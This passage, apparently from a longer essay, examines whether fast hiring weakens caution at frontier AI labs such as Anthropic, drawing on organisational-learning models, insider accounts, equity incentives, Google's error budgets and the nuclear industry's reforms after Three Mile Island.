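She may also be right and still change nothing if other well-informed people agree with the code and outnumber her. Kavanagh (2011) notes in *The Lost Experiment in Exploration and Exploitation* that the simulation also assumes an organisation can tell who is right most often. A lab could track people's accuracy in forecasting how long security upgrades take, but not in predicting a catastrophe that has never happened, so colleagues will probably judge those predictions by the speaker's rank and confidence.

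The benefit also depends on whom the organisation recruits. The newcomers in March's model had random beliefs, and he warned that turnover would do much less good if recruits were already close to the organisational code. If a lab's culture interview works, the lab hires people who are already close to the code, at least on the questions the interview covers.

Later researchers have extended the simulation with features such as a hierarchy or people learning directly from each other. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* made the simulated organisation more realistic in several ways and again found that a low level of turnover helped and offset some of the harm from fast socialisation. These simulations show that the argument is consistent, but they do not show how fast people at a real company learn or how much turnover it should have.

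March had already tried something similar with real people after becoming the first dean of social sciences at the University of California's new Irvine campus in 1964. He and his colleagues hired about 45 academics over the next few years. Kavanagh, who interviewed many of those involved, reports that they looked for people with interesting ideas, whether or not they agreed with those ideas. The recruits included anthropologists and William Sharpe, a financial economist who later won a Nobel Prize.

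March expected more failures than successes, and one colleague recalled that some of the faculty were quite gifted and others were not. Sharpe used to say it was an interesting experiment but "unfortunately all the rats died". A lab that hired for variety this way would need to keep the failures away from anything dangerous.

### How quickly employees adapt

Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Enculturation Trajectories*, measured how newcomers adapted at a mid-sized American technology firm. They analysed 10.24 million internal emails that 601 employees exchanged over five years. For each employee and month, they sorted the words she sent and received into 64 categories, such as pronouns, negations and swearing. These categories capture how people write more than what they write about, so two engineers don't look alike merely because they are repairing the same server. The researchers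 then calculated

cultural fit = −log JS(O, I)

where O and I are the shares of each category in her outgoing and incoming emails. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1 if they have no categories in common. Fit therefore rises as she writes more like the people who write to her.

Newcomers adapted fastest at first, and on average reached the firm's mean level of fit by the end of their first year. Employees with high fit had a 48% chance of becoming managers within three years, compared with about 32% for those with median fit and 18% for those with low fit. Employees with low fit had a 46% chance of being forced out in the same period, four times the chance for those with median fit.

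Low initial fit harmed newcomers less than low fit that persisted. Newcomers who started with low fit but adapted quickly were less likely to lose their jobs than those who started with median fit and adapted at the median rate. People who later chose to leave adapted like everyone else at first, but their fit began to decline about halfway through their time at the firm.

The firm's head of personnel told Srivastava and colleagues that the firm strongly emphasized hiring for cultural fit, yet new employees still varied widely. This is some evidence that a culture interview won't admit only people who think alike. But the variety may not last, because employees who don't adapt tend to lose their jobs. Their departures could make a company more uniform even if nobody changed their mind.

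This was one firm, and only 68 of the employees were forced out. People who were bad at their jobs may also have written differently for some other reason. Above all, writing style doesn't measure belief, since the payments engineer could pick up her colleagues' habit of swearing within weeks and still think their release plan reckless. Srivastava and colleagues accept that some people put on a front, but argue that this is tiring and that such people often end up changing their views or leaving.

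In *Alignment at Work*, Doyle, Goldberg and colleagues developed a measure meant to distinguish employees who have internalized a culture from those who have only adjusted their language to it. The difference matters to a lab because employees who have internalized the culture no longer have their doubts, while those who have only adjusted their language still do and might voice them after an incident, when colleagues are more willing to listen.

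### What insiders report

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, works hard to get employees to share a view of the company's purpose. He said in February 2026 that he spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on the company's culture, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*. Every two weeks he gives the company an hour-long talk, known as the Dario Vision Quest, from a three- or four-page document on subjects from product strategy to geopolitics. A large fraction of the staff attends, and someone who joined nine months ago could have heard about 19 of these talks.

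In March's terms, this probably speeds up socialisation. It also carries the danger Janis saw in leaders who state their views before others have spoken. But Amodei says he acknowledges problems openly and avoids what he calls "corpo speak". If so, a newcomer learns things from him that would otherwise take her months to find out, and she has more to argue with.

The journalist Rowland Manthorpe noticed how widely Anthropic employees repeat the company's beliefs. In *Notes on Anthropic*, he describes interviewing a researcher, Miles McCain, about AI misleading people. Afterwards McCain mentioned a former professor who thought AI would greatly improve the quality of advice people get. When Manthorpe told McCain he should have brought this up in the interview, McCain replied, "That's not the Anthropic way." McCain may have been joking, but he had left out a more hopeful opinion he knew of,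 as groups do when they pass over facts that don't suit the common view.

Vendrov's more detailed account describes how he disagreed and gradually stopped pressing the point. He joined expecting to help plan how Anthropic's models could benefit people. By November 2022 he had found that the company had already made most of those decisions and was pursuing uses such as automated customer support to fund larger models. He also didn't see how its approach to making models safe would work for much more capable ones. But he set these concerns aside ("I swallow my doubts," he writes) because his colleagues were brilliant, their approach was empirical, and he knew that he liked his own grand theories too much.

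He kept losing the arguments, but his doubts came back. His manager suggested working longer hours to fit in the projects he believed in. One night he lay awake worrying that Anthropic and OpenAI were both building assistants with the character of a "traumatized bureaucrat". He shared this worry with a stranger on Twitter.

Vendrov's disagreement survived induction but did the company little good. He had been worried about AI before he joined, which shows that a person can share the founding cohort's main belief and still feel unable to change its plans. He may also have struggled to change them because he was junior, or because he was wrong. He describes himself as burned out when he arrived, and his memoir is weighted towards emotionally intense moments because he remembers them best.

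Vendrov praised how Anthropic's leaders took criticism, and there is other evidence that staff can disagree with them. Amodei answers employees' questions in writing on Slack, the company's internal chat, and an employee commenting online describes arguing internally for things that would cost the company money. All of this suggests that employees aren't afraid to object. But views within the company could still become more uniform if leaders welcomed every objection and then persuaded each person who raised one.

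### Joining with one's eyes open

Joe Carlsmith considered this problem before starting at Anthropic, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He had spent about seven years studying the risks of AI at Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, and was joining Anthropic to help define the character of its model Claude. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and believed he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical Anthropic leader or employee.

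Carlsmith feared that the company might be something of an echo chamber, because people are "quite epistemically permeable", meaning they absorb the views of those around them. He had also heard that its staff were prone to groupthink and too confident in the company's commitment to safety, partly because of its leaders. He couldn't judge this from outside and planned to see for himself.

He took some precautions. He had already published many of his main views, he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with each other about AI, and he wanted to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose value. He and Anthropic also agreed that he could write without the company's approval on subjects other than his work there.

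But he refused to promise that his views would never move towards those of his colleagues. That seems right, because someone who decides in advance to learn nothing from better-informed colleagues will stay different but won't be much use to them.

Carlsmith's case also shows that socialisation can work against caution. A very worried newcomer who drifts towards the company's average becomes less worried, while an unworried engineer who does so becomes more worried. Induction could therefore keep outsider hires from diluting a lab's caution, but also make its most alarmed employees less worried.

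### Three reasons for agreeing

Suppose that a year after joining, the payments engineer agrees with her colleagues that a careful company does more good at the frontier than away from it. She could agree for at least three reasons, which call for different responses.

| Reason | When she comes to agree | What probably happens if she leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection: the lab hired her because she agreed | Before she arrives | She still agrees |
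| Persuasion: colleagues gave her arguments and evidence | As she hears them | She mostly still agrees |
| Self-interest: agreeing is good for her income, status or friendships | As she comes to have more to lose | Her agreement may fade |

If a lab hires people because they hold a belief, their agreement is not evidence for or against that belief, however many of them there are.

Good arguments should persuade a newcomer, and employees of a frontier lab see evidence that outsiders don't. But the lab also selected the people persuading her, and they have their own interests. Even if money and status don't sway her, she may hear mostly the arguments that her colleagues find convincing. She could have a good reason each time she changes her mind and still end up with a one-sided view.

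Self-interest is the most suspicious of the three, and people disagree about how much of it comes from money. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why someone who would help shape Claude should own shares that might lose value if he concluded that a model was unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that equity had little effect on their own decisions, and that social and professional surroundings distort people's views far more. Another comment lists such pressures, including a secure high-status job, not wanting to hurt people's feelings, and the pleasure of being "in the know".

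A reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the employee agreed that this was a risk. The employee also explained that giving shares away doesn't solve the problem. They had pledged half their equity to charity, but their colleagues' much larger pledges would support similar causes, so even with no shares they would have had almost as strong a charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. Pledging equity may therefore show that someone is unselfish, but it doesn't make them impartial.

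A lab could learn more about why its employees agree by asking them what they believe before they start and again each year. A rise in agreement after they join would point to persuasion or self-interest, while agreement from the first day would point to selection. The lab would need to put the same questions to similar people who turned down its offers, because news about AI changes the views of people outside the lab too. Asking employees again after they leave would help separate persuasion from self-interest, although those who leave are not a random sample. Carlsmith's post records one person's starting views in unusual detail, but a lab would need answers from hundreds of people.

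In the meantime, a lab can at least hear from newcomers before they adapt. It could ask each new employee to write down, within the first few weeks, what seems wrong or unjustified about the company's plans, and review the list with her six months later. By then she will know which of her objections were naive, and the list will remind her of any she dropped without getting an answer.

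## Whether hires without AI risk commitments weaken caution

According to the dilution argument, fast hiring can make a lab less cautious. An engineer who has never worried about catastrophe sees less reason to delay a launch, and as people like her become the majority, the lab starts to take risks that its founders would have refused. The argument depends on induction not making every newcomer as worried as the founders, or on people arriving faster than the lab can persuade them.

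The common claim that growth weakens a safety culture depends on at least five steps, any of which could fail.

| Step | Evidence it would need |
| --- | --- |
| The committed share of the staff falls | What employees believe about AI risk, by date of joining |
| Fewer people object to a risky decision | Records of who objected to past launches |
| Objecting costs more | Promotions, pay and departures of people who objected, compared with similar colleagues who didn't |
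| New managers come from the new majority | What managers believe, by date of promotion |
| Shares in the company reward speed | Whether employees with more to gain from a rising share price favour faster launches |

The process could also accelerate, since managers from the new majority would do the next round of hiring. No lab appears to have published the records needed to test these steps. The public evidence is mostly headcounts, remarks by insiders and a few decisions with known dates.

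### Fewer objectors, or lonelier ones

Suppose 90% of the 940 people Anthropic employed at the end of 2024 had an AI risk commitment, and all of them stayed. Suppose also that 41% of the 4,360 people added by September 2026 had one, as in the earlier example with coached applicants. Both percentages are invented. The committed share would have fallen from 90% to 50%, but the number of committed employees would have tripled, from about 850 to more than 2,600.

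A lab in that position has more people than before who can run safety tests, warn a regulator or resign in protest. If caution depends on the number of such people, growth has strengthened it. But most objections come up in small meetings, where it matters who attends. If a share p of the staff is committed to reducing AI risk and teams of six form at random, the chance that a team has at least one committed member is 1 − (1 − p)⁶. The chance of at least two is lower by 6p(1 − p)⁵.

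| Committed share of staff | Teams with at least one committed member | Teams with at least two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 98% | 89% |
| 25% | 82% | 47% |
| 10% | 47% | 11% |

The last column matters because a lone objector is under much more pressure than one with an ally. In the experiments described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), people judged which of three lines matched another in length after several actors had given the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors in about 37% of trials, but only about a quarter as often when one other person answered correctly. At a committed share of 25%, most teams would still include someone who worries about catastrophe, but more than half would have nobody to back that person up. Open objection could therefore decline well before worried employees become rare.

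Teams don't form at random. If the staff with AI risk commitments are concentrated in safety research, a product team may have none of them, even at a lab where most employees worry about AI risk.

### Nine months

The speed of this change depends on how fast new hires replace or outnumber existing staff. If headcount doubles in nine months and nobody leaves, half the employees have joined in that time, so the median tenure is nine months. That matches Paul Kedrosky's estimate for Anthropic, which EconoTimes reported in November 2026.

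Anthropic's own headcounts allow a check. Going from 940 to 5,300 people in 21 months takes about two and a half doublings, or one every 8.4 months. Departures shorten the median further, because the company has to replace the people who leave as well as grow. With steady growth at a monthly rate g and departures at a monthly rate d,

median tenure = ln 2 / (g + d)

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. If that means a fifth of Anthropic's new hires leave within two years, the monthly departure rate, d, is about 0.009. With a monthly growth rate, g, of 0.082, median tenure is about seven and a half months. Kedrosky's estimate therefore looks sound, although hiring was surely not steady.

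A staff majority committed to reducing AI risk can disappear in less than a year if most new hires don't share that commitment. But tenure shows only how quickly the staff could change, and some of the newest employees may be the most worried. Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic over safety after four months there.

### What insiders report

The claim that growth has strained Anthropic's culture rests on five people who spoke to Nolan, three of them former employees. Former employees may be more critical than those who stayed, and a culture can weaken during growth for reasons other than new staff.

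Dario Amodei reportedly has his own doubts about why some new employees join. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites a source who said Amodei was concerned about new talent coming for the money and not the mission. Three weeks later Axios reported, again from an unnamed source, that he had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Both reports could come from the same person. If they are accurate, the chief executive thinks the company's culture interview lets through people it is supposed to screen out. He would know more about this than an outsider, but he can't know most of the company's thousands of employees well.

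An AI risk commitment involves both worrying about AI and being willing to give something up. Someone who joins a lab for the money may still worry about AI but be less willing to make sacrifices. An employee might sincerely put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still vote for a launch because the money would pay off her mortgage.

Fortune (2026) quotes Marks, an Anthropic researcher, as writing in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This pattern would follow from the first step of the dilution argument if senior people mostly joined early and junior people late. But it counts against the fourth step, because the people with the most authority would still be the most worried. Senior staff may also be more concerned because they see more of what unreleased models do. A survey that separated rank from date of joining could distinguish these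 explanations.

Coxon, who worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote about why people who fear AI keep building it. For OpenAI, his first explanation was that many of the staff had not deeply internalised what was at stake. This is close to the dilution argument, but he was describing how seriously people took the danger, not when or why they were hired.

Zvi Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic, argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic's recruitment and its own efforts have produced a safety culture that is fairly strong but still falls short. On that view, selecting staff has helped, but the problem may need more than careful staff can provide.

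### Two resignations

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, which works on model safety, until he left in February 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes his farewell letter, in which he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organisation, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

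The Decoder connects the letter to commercial growth, including money from authoritarian governments and work with the US defence department. In the quoted passage, Sharma doesn't name a decision or blame new colleagues. He includes himself among those who found it hard to live up to their values, which suggests the difficulty was pressure on committed people more than a shortage of them. According to Future Humanism, he also wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", not just from AI or bioweapons.

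Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 with a series of posts accusing both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He told Axios he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by exaggerating the importance of its technology. He still held shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners in its oversight.

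Neither man therefore describes a lab where careless newcomers outvoted careful veterans. But each departure slightly lowered the share of employees committed to reducing AI risk. If many such employees leave because they dislike the company's direction, the staff becomes less cautious even without new hires.

The response to Coxon also bears on whether objecting has become risky for employees. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and added that the company had no plan yet. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". An employee who wanted to voice alarm that week would have joined many others, some of them senior. But agreeing that AI is dangerous is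 easier than delaying a product, and an employee who objected to a particular launch might have received less support.

paddo concludes that the disagreement was never about the facts. If so, more employees who share the fear would not settle it.

### Who made the decisions

The decisions that critics object to most came from people whose commitment to AI safety is not in much doubt. The clearest case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's precautions for increasingly capable models. The policy had included a pledge to stop training models beyond a certain level of capability unless the company could guarantee adequate safety measures. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, citing competitive pressure and a lack of regulation. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) describes the pledge as a promise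 to halt development if the company failed to control the risks.

Ordinary employees did not control that policy. Under the version Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, became responsible scaling officer that month. The founders were well placed to make a different decision, which suggests that their beliefs alone may not be enough to keep a lab cautious.

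Dilution could still have played a part, because leaders think about how their staff will react. Dropping the pledge in a company of a few hundred worried people might have caused a revolt, but by 2026 the leaders may have expected only grumbling. Nobody outside the company knows whether they considered this.

It is harder to attribute an earlier decision, the commercial strategy that Vendrov found already settled in late 2022, to hires without AI risk commitments. People with those commitments chose the strategy before there was a large uncommitted workforce to influence them.

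Leaders chose to hire more than 4,000 people in under two years. They could have reduced the risk of diluting caution by growing more slowly or screening applicants more strictly.

The leaders' influence on employees' beliefs makes the two explanations harder to separate. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes The Washington Post as saying that Amodei's essays, memos and talks have established "a constellation of beliefs". If most employees take their view of acceptable risk from him, hiring many newcomers might change little while he stays cautious, and veterans and newcomers alike might become less cautious if he did.

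### Careful people in a race

A company can act irresponsibly even when its employees are responsible, partly because of the division of labour. A researcher tests a model honestly, an engineer secures it and a lawyer checks the contracts, but none of them decides whether the company should train the next one, so the company can still move too fast.

Competition is the other reason. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The signatories, who include Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, write that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Marks likewise wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible"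 competitors.

A small example shows how this pressure works on people who care only about avoiding catastrophe. The leaders of one lab believe that its choice and a rival's choice lead to these chances of disaster, all of them invented:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Lab slows down** | 2% | 9% |
| **Lab races** | 6% | 8% |

The lab should slow down if its rival does, because a 2% risk is better than a 6% risk. If the rival races, the lab should race too, because its leaders think a careful company at the frontier makes the world slightly safer. Replacing every employee with someone deeply worried about AI would not change either conclusion. The lab would act differently if it had a reason to trust that the rival will slow down.

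The argument for racing depends on the difference between 8% and 9%, which nobody can measure. If the true figure for slowing down alone were 7%, the lab would be making the world more dangerous while believing it was making the world safer. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped to justify pushing ahead. An AI risk commitment may make this mistake more likely, because someone who thinks a careless rival could end the world has a stronger reason to race than someone who just likes building software.

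The example also shows where dilution could do real damage. A lab run by people who care only about revenue would probably race whatever its rivals did. While rivals are racing, an observer can't distinguish it from the committed lab. Once rivals are willing to slow down, it breaks the agreement that the committed lab would accept. A lab could therefore lose its caution during years of competition without anyone noticing until rivals were willing to slow down.

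### Who gains from a rising share price

The last step of the dilution argument concerns money. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at an initial price of $83 a share, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026). An estimated 598 employees other than the founders held at least $100 million each.

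The average is a poor guide to what a typical newcomer holds. For 5,300 people, it implies a total of about $212 billion. If the 598 richest held $100 million each, the others would average about $32 million, or about $13 million if the richest held $250 million each. Many of the most recent arrivals presumably have much less, and those who joined within the past six months may not yet own any shares outright.

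The largest stakes mostly belong to people who joined early, who are the more cautious group according to the dilution argument. Their stakes could make them more or less willing to support a delay. They have the most to lose if a delay lowers the share price, but someone who already has $100 million can afford to object and be fired. A newcomer who received her shares at a high price needs further growth to become rich, but she also has less to walk away from, as Coxon did.

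A shareholder has reason to want good security and reliable products as well as speed, because a serious accident could destroy much of the company's value. But she can't lose more than her stake, even if a catastrophe costs the rest of the world far more. Shares therefore encourage much less care about accidents that would hurt everyone than about those that would hurt the company. This applies to founders and outside investors as well as to new hires. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) describes the pressure Anthropic now faces from shareholders to profit from a technology its own leaders call an existential threat. The founders' voting control partly protects them from investor pressure, but they still have their own interest in the share price.

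### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic's leaders don't accept that the company has lost its caution. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of AI systems that put safety and humans at the centre. At the stock market launch, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

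Amodei's fuller defence is what he calls the race to the top, in which a company that builds AI carefully and still succeeds commercially shows others that it can be done and pushes them to copy its practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field and that Anthropic has made many mistakes. But he says it has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

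Some of these sacrifices are visible. Axios reports that Anthropic lost government contracts after refusing to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology, and that it limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyber operations. Axios says the overall effect on revenue is unclear, since Anthropic's Claude app became the most popular in US app stores after the dispute with the military. The promise to stop is harder to assess because the same leaders would decide whether the condition had been met.

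New hires contribute to the race to the top. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do so, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This works only if people choose Anthropic for its practices. A candidate who came for the shares could truthfully give a rival only a financial reason. If Amodei's reported worry about motives is right, a growing share of such hires would weaken his influence on other labs as well as caution inside his own.

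The order of events gives Anthropic some support. Its staff was larger and newer in the autumn of 2026 than ever before, yet Amodei argued then for slower progress and committed the company to embedded evaluators. On the day of the listing, Huamani reports, he compared pacing to driving at 90 miles an hour in a car that could do 200. If the mix of employees determined how cautious the company was, its commitments should have weakened steadily. Instead, its leaders loosened one in February and added others from September, which looks more like a few people responding to events. It remains uncertain whether the company will keep the new commitments when they become expensive.

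### When start-ups change their model

Research on ordinary companies suggests that a change at the top can itself cause dilution. In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) studied how the leaders of young high-technology firms in Silicon Valley thought about employment. Leaders differed in what they expected to keep people at the company (attachment to the firm, interesting work or money), how they controlled the work, and whether they hired for skill, potential or cultural fit. Some later switched to a different employment model.

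Firms that changed their model lost more employees, and this turnover hurt their performance. The departures seem to have been concentrated among the longest-serving staff, which Baron and colleagues took as a sign that these employees had become disenchanted because the firm was no longer the kind they had joined.

Amodei reportedly fears this kind of shift, from people who stay for the mission to people who stay for the money. At a safety-focused lab, competition could lead the founders to drop a pledge. Some of the most committed employees might then leave, and the lab might replace them with people who never cared about the pledge. The leaders' decision would have caused both the loss of commitment among staff and the company's reduced caution, but a later observer might conclude that the new staff had made the company less cautious. The study can't show that this has happened at any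 AI lab, and some of the firms in it may have changed their model because they were already in trouble.

A second study, *The Strength of Corporate Culture and the Reliability of Firm Performance* (Sørensen, 2002), concerns what a company loses when its shared norms weaken. It compared large companies by the strength of their culture, meaning how widely employees shared its norms and how firmly they held them. Executives at other companies in the same industry rated each company's culture. Companies with strong cultures had steadier financial results in stable industries, but that advantage largely disappeared in volatile ones.

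Sørensen's explanation draws on March's work on organisational learning. People who agree on what to do carry out familiar tasks consistently, but are slower to notice when those tasks need to change. Frontier AI is a very volatile industry, so a lab may benefit less from a uniform culture than its founders expect, and lose less when newcomers make that culture more varied.

This offers only limited reassurance. A company can have steady profits without being consistently cautious, and a strong culture can be a reckless one. For some tasks, a lab also wants uniformity even when its environment is changing. For example, checking who can copy the model files doesn't help if nine teams do it and a tenth decides the rule is out of date.

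### Telling dilution from pressure at the top

The two explanations predict different things, at least in their pure forms.

| What to look at | If dilution is the main cause | If pressure at the top is the main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objections to a risky launch | Few people object | Many object and leaders go ahead anyway |
| People doing the same job who joined at different times | Later hires accept more risk | Date of joining makes little difference |
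| When a lab loosens its policies | Gradually, as the staff changes | Soon after a rival's release or a fundraising round |
| Small labs whose staff are still mostly committed | They stay cautious | They loosen their policies too |
| Teams within one lab | Those with fewer committed members take more risks | They change at about the same time |

The public evidence fits pressure on leaders better than dilution by new hires. Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its pledge, its founders chose a commercial path when the staff was small and mostly committed to reducing AI risk, and the two best-known recent resignations concerned pressure and pace. But this evidence is biased toward events that make news, such as policy changes and angry resignations. If dilution works mainly by reducing how many objections people raise, reporters would rarely find it.

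The timing of a decline in caution would also be weak evidence that new hires caused it, because Anthropic's headcount, its revenue and the intensity of competition all rose together. Comparing teams within one company at one time avoids this problem, because they all face the same rivals and share price. A researcher would still have to compare similar jobs, since early hires are more likely to work in research and later ones in sales, and those jobs involve different risks.

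Embedded evaluators could collect some of this evidence. Before each major release decision, they could privately ask a sample of staff whether they would delay the release, then compare the answers with the objections staff raised. If few employees wanted a delay and most of those were early hires, the more likely problem would be that newer hires had diluted the lab's caution. If many wanted a delay but kept quiet, the lab would have made objecting too risky. If they objected and the lab went ahead anyway, hiring more people like them would not have changed the result.

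## What engineers from mature industries bring

A lab can gain from engineers' experience in other industries even if it hires only people who share its founders' fears. An engineer who has kept a payments network running for ten years has dealt with failures that a researcher just out of a doctorate has only read about. But the engineer has mostly learned to prevent problems that have happened before, and the founders of a safety-focused lab worry most about something that hasn't happened yet.

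### How the routines work

Suppose the payments engineer wants to change how a lab's servers distribute users' requests. Change control requires her to write down what she will change, how she will notice if it goes wrong and how she will undo it, and to get a colleague's approval. In a staged release, she then applies the change to perhaps 1% of the traffic, a stage engineers call a canary, and watches for errors before going further.

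Least-privilege access means that people and programs can reach only what their work requires. Our engineer can change the servers but can't copy the model, so an intruder who steals her password can't copy it either.

If a change fails overnight, an alert goes to the on-call engineer, who can reverse it without waking a manager. Google's developers also spend some time looking after live systems, according to TechBeacon's *SRE in practice*, so they have an incentive to understand how their code behaves in use.

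After an incident, the team holds a blameless review to work out what happened minute by minute and which safeguards were missing. The team doesn't punish the person who made the mistake, because people who expect punishment hide their errors, and then nobody can fix the causes.

A clever researcher could learn all of this in an afternoon. Experience probably helps most with the much harder task of continuing to do it in a week when everybody wants to launch.

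### Forty-three minutes a month

Developers usually want to release new features quickly, while the engineers responsible for reliability want fewer changes. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, explains that the two groups are judged on different results and have different information, so the outcome can depend on who negotiates better. Google's solution is an error budget, a limit set in advance on how much a service may fail.

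If the target is 99.9% uptime, the budget for a 30-day month is

0.001 × 30 × 24 × 60 = 43.2 minutes of downtime

An invented month shows how a team might spend it.

| Day | What happens | Minutes used | Minutes left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | A faulty release takes the service down for 12 minutes | 12 | 31.2 |
| 9 | A network failure takes it down for 9 minutes | 9 | 22.2 |
| 12 | A release fails for 20 minutes, but only on a canary with 5% of the traffic | 1 | 21.2 |
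| 19 | A release skips the canary and fails everywhere for 25 minutes | 25 | −3.8 |

The reliability engineers can't block a release before day 19 just because it makes them nervous, and after that the developers can't release new features until the next month, however good their reasons. The developers also have a motive to use canaries, which try a release on a small share of traffic first, since the last failure would have counted as only 1.25 minutes if it had reached just 5% of the traffic. The network failure counts even though the developers didn't cause it, because users don't care whose fault it was.

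Google usually measures availability by failed requests instead of minutes of downtime, and sets its targets quarterly. It doesn't try to make services as reliable as possible. For a service with $1 million in revenue, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth about $900, so the company shouldn't do it if it costs more than that.

An error budget works only if someone can stop a launch. A team that repeatedly has to delay features may ask for a looser target, which Google allows, so the dispute moves from individual launches to the choice of target. A lab under competitive pressure could loosen its target much as Anthropic loosened its scaling policy. Changing a target does leave a record, though, unlike most arguments lost in meetings.

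### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Civil nuclear power in the United States is probably the best historical test of discipline imported from other industries. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators made matters worse, and part of the reactor's core melted, though nobody was hurt. According to *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* (Blandford and May, 2012), a presidential commission found that the same valve problem had occurred 11 times elsewhere, but the companies hadn't shared what they learned. It also found that executives saw nuclear plants as no different from coal or gas plants, and that operators sometimes believed a plant was safe because it complied with the rules.

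By the end of 1979 the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. Its first chief executive was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had served under Hyman Rickover, the head of the navy's reactor programme. The navy had an extraordinary safety record, and Blandford and May see the navy's influence in INPO's emphasis on plants assessing themselves and correcting the problems they find.

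*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) studies the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for the oil industry. About 20 people inspect each site every two years. A third are permanent inspectors, and the others are on loan from the industry, though never from the company under inspection. The process takes five to six weeks and ends in a grade from 1 to 5. Once a year, INPO's president reads out every site's grade in a private room to the chief executives of all the companies, and an executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot. Better grades also lower insurance premiums.

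INPO showed its power at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. From 1984 on, its inspectors found serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), shut the plant down. An INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several executives lost their jobs.

The industry's results improved. In the 1980s a typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year and produced 63% of its maximum output. By 2011 it had none in a typical year and produced 91%. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which draws on more than a hundred interviews, depicts INPO as a powerful force for change. INPO is still active and helped prepare the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

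It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO, let alone from the navy. The NRC introduced its own reforms after the accident, including new equipment requirements. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) linked later changes in the ownership and regulation of power plants to a 10% increase in nuclear operating performance. An industry account, Reliabilityweb's *learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*, credits leadership, self-regulation, safety culture and first-line supervisors, all of which changed over the same years. Because INPO covered the whole industry, researchers have no similar American plants outside it for comparison.

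The system also failed at least once. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only three-eighths of an inch of steel in places. Prosecutors later charged two former employees and a contractor over a cover-up. Blandford and May call the episode a management failure by the owner, the NRC and INPO.

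They also noticed that companies more readily adopted lessons that made a plant more efficient, such as better operating procedures, than lessons that required spending money now to avoid an uncertain disaster, such as a flood. An AI lab has the same incentives. Customers notice outages, so the lab will probably welcome an engineer who prevents them, but it may be less keen on one who wants to spend money preventing a disaster that might never come.

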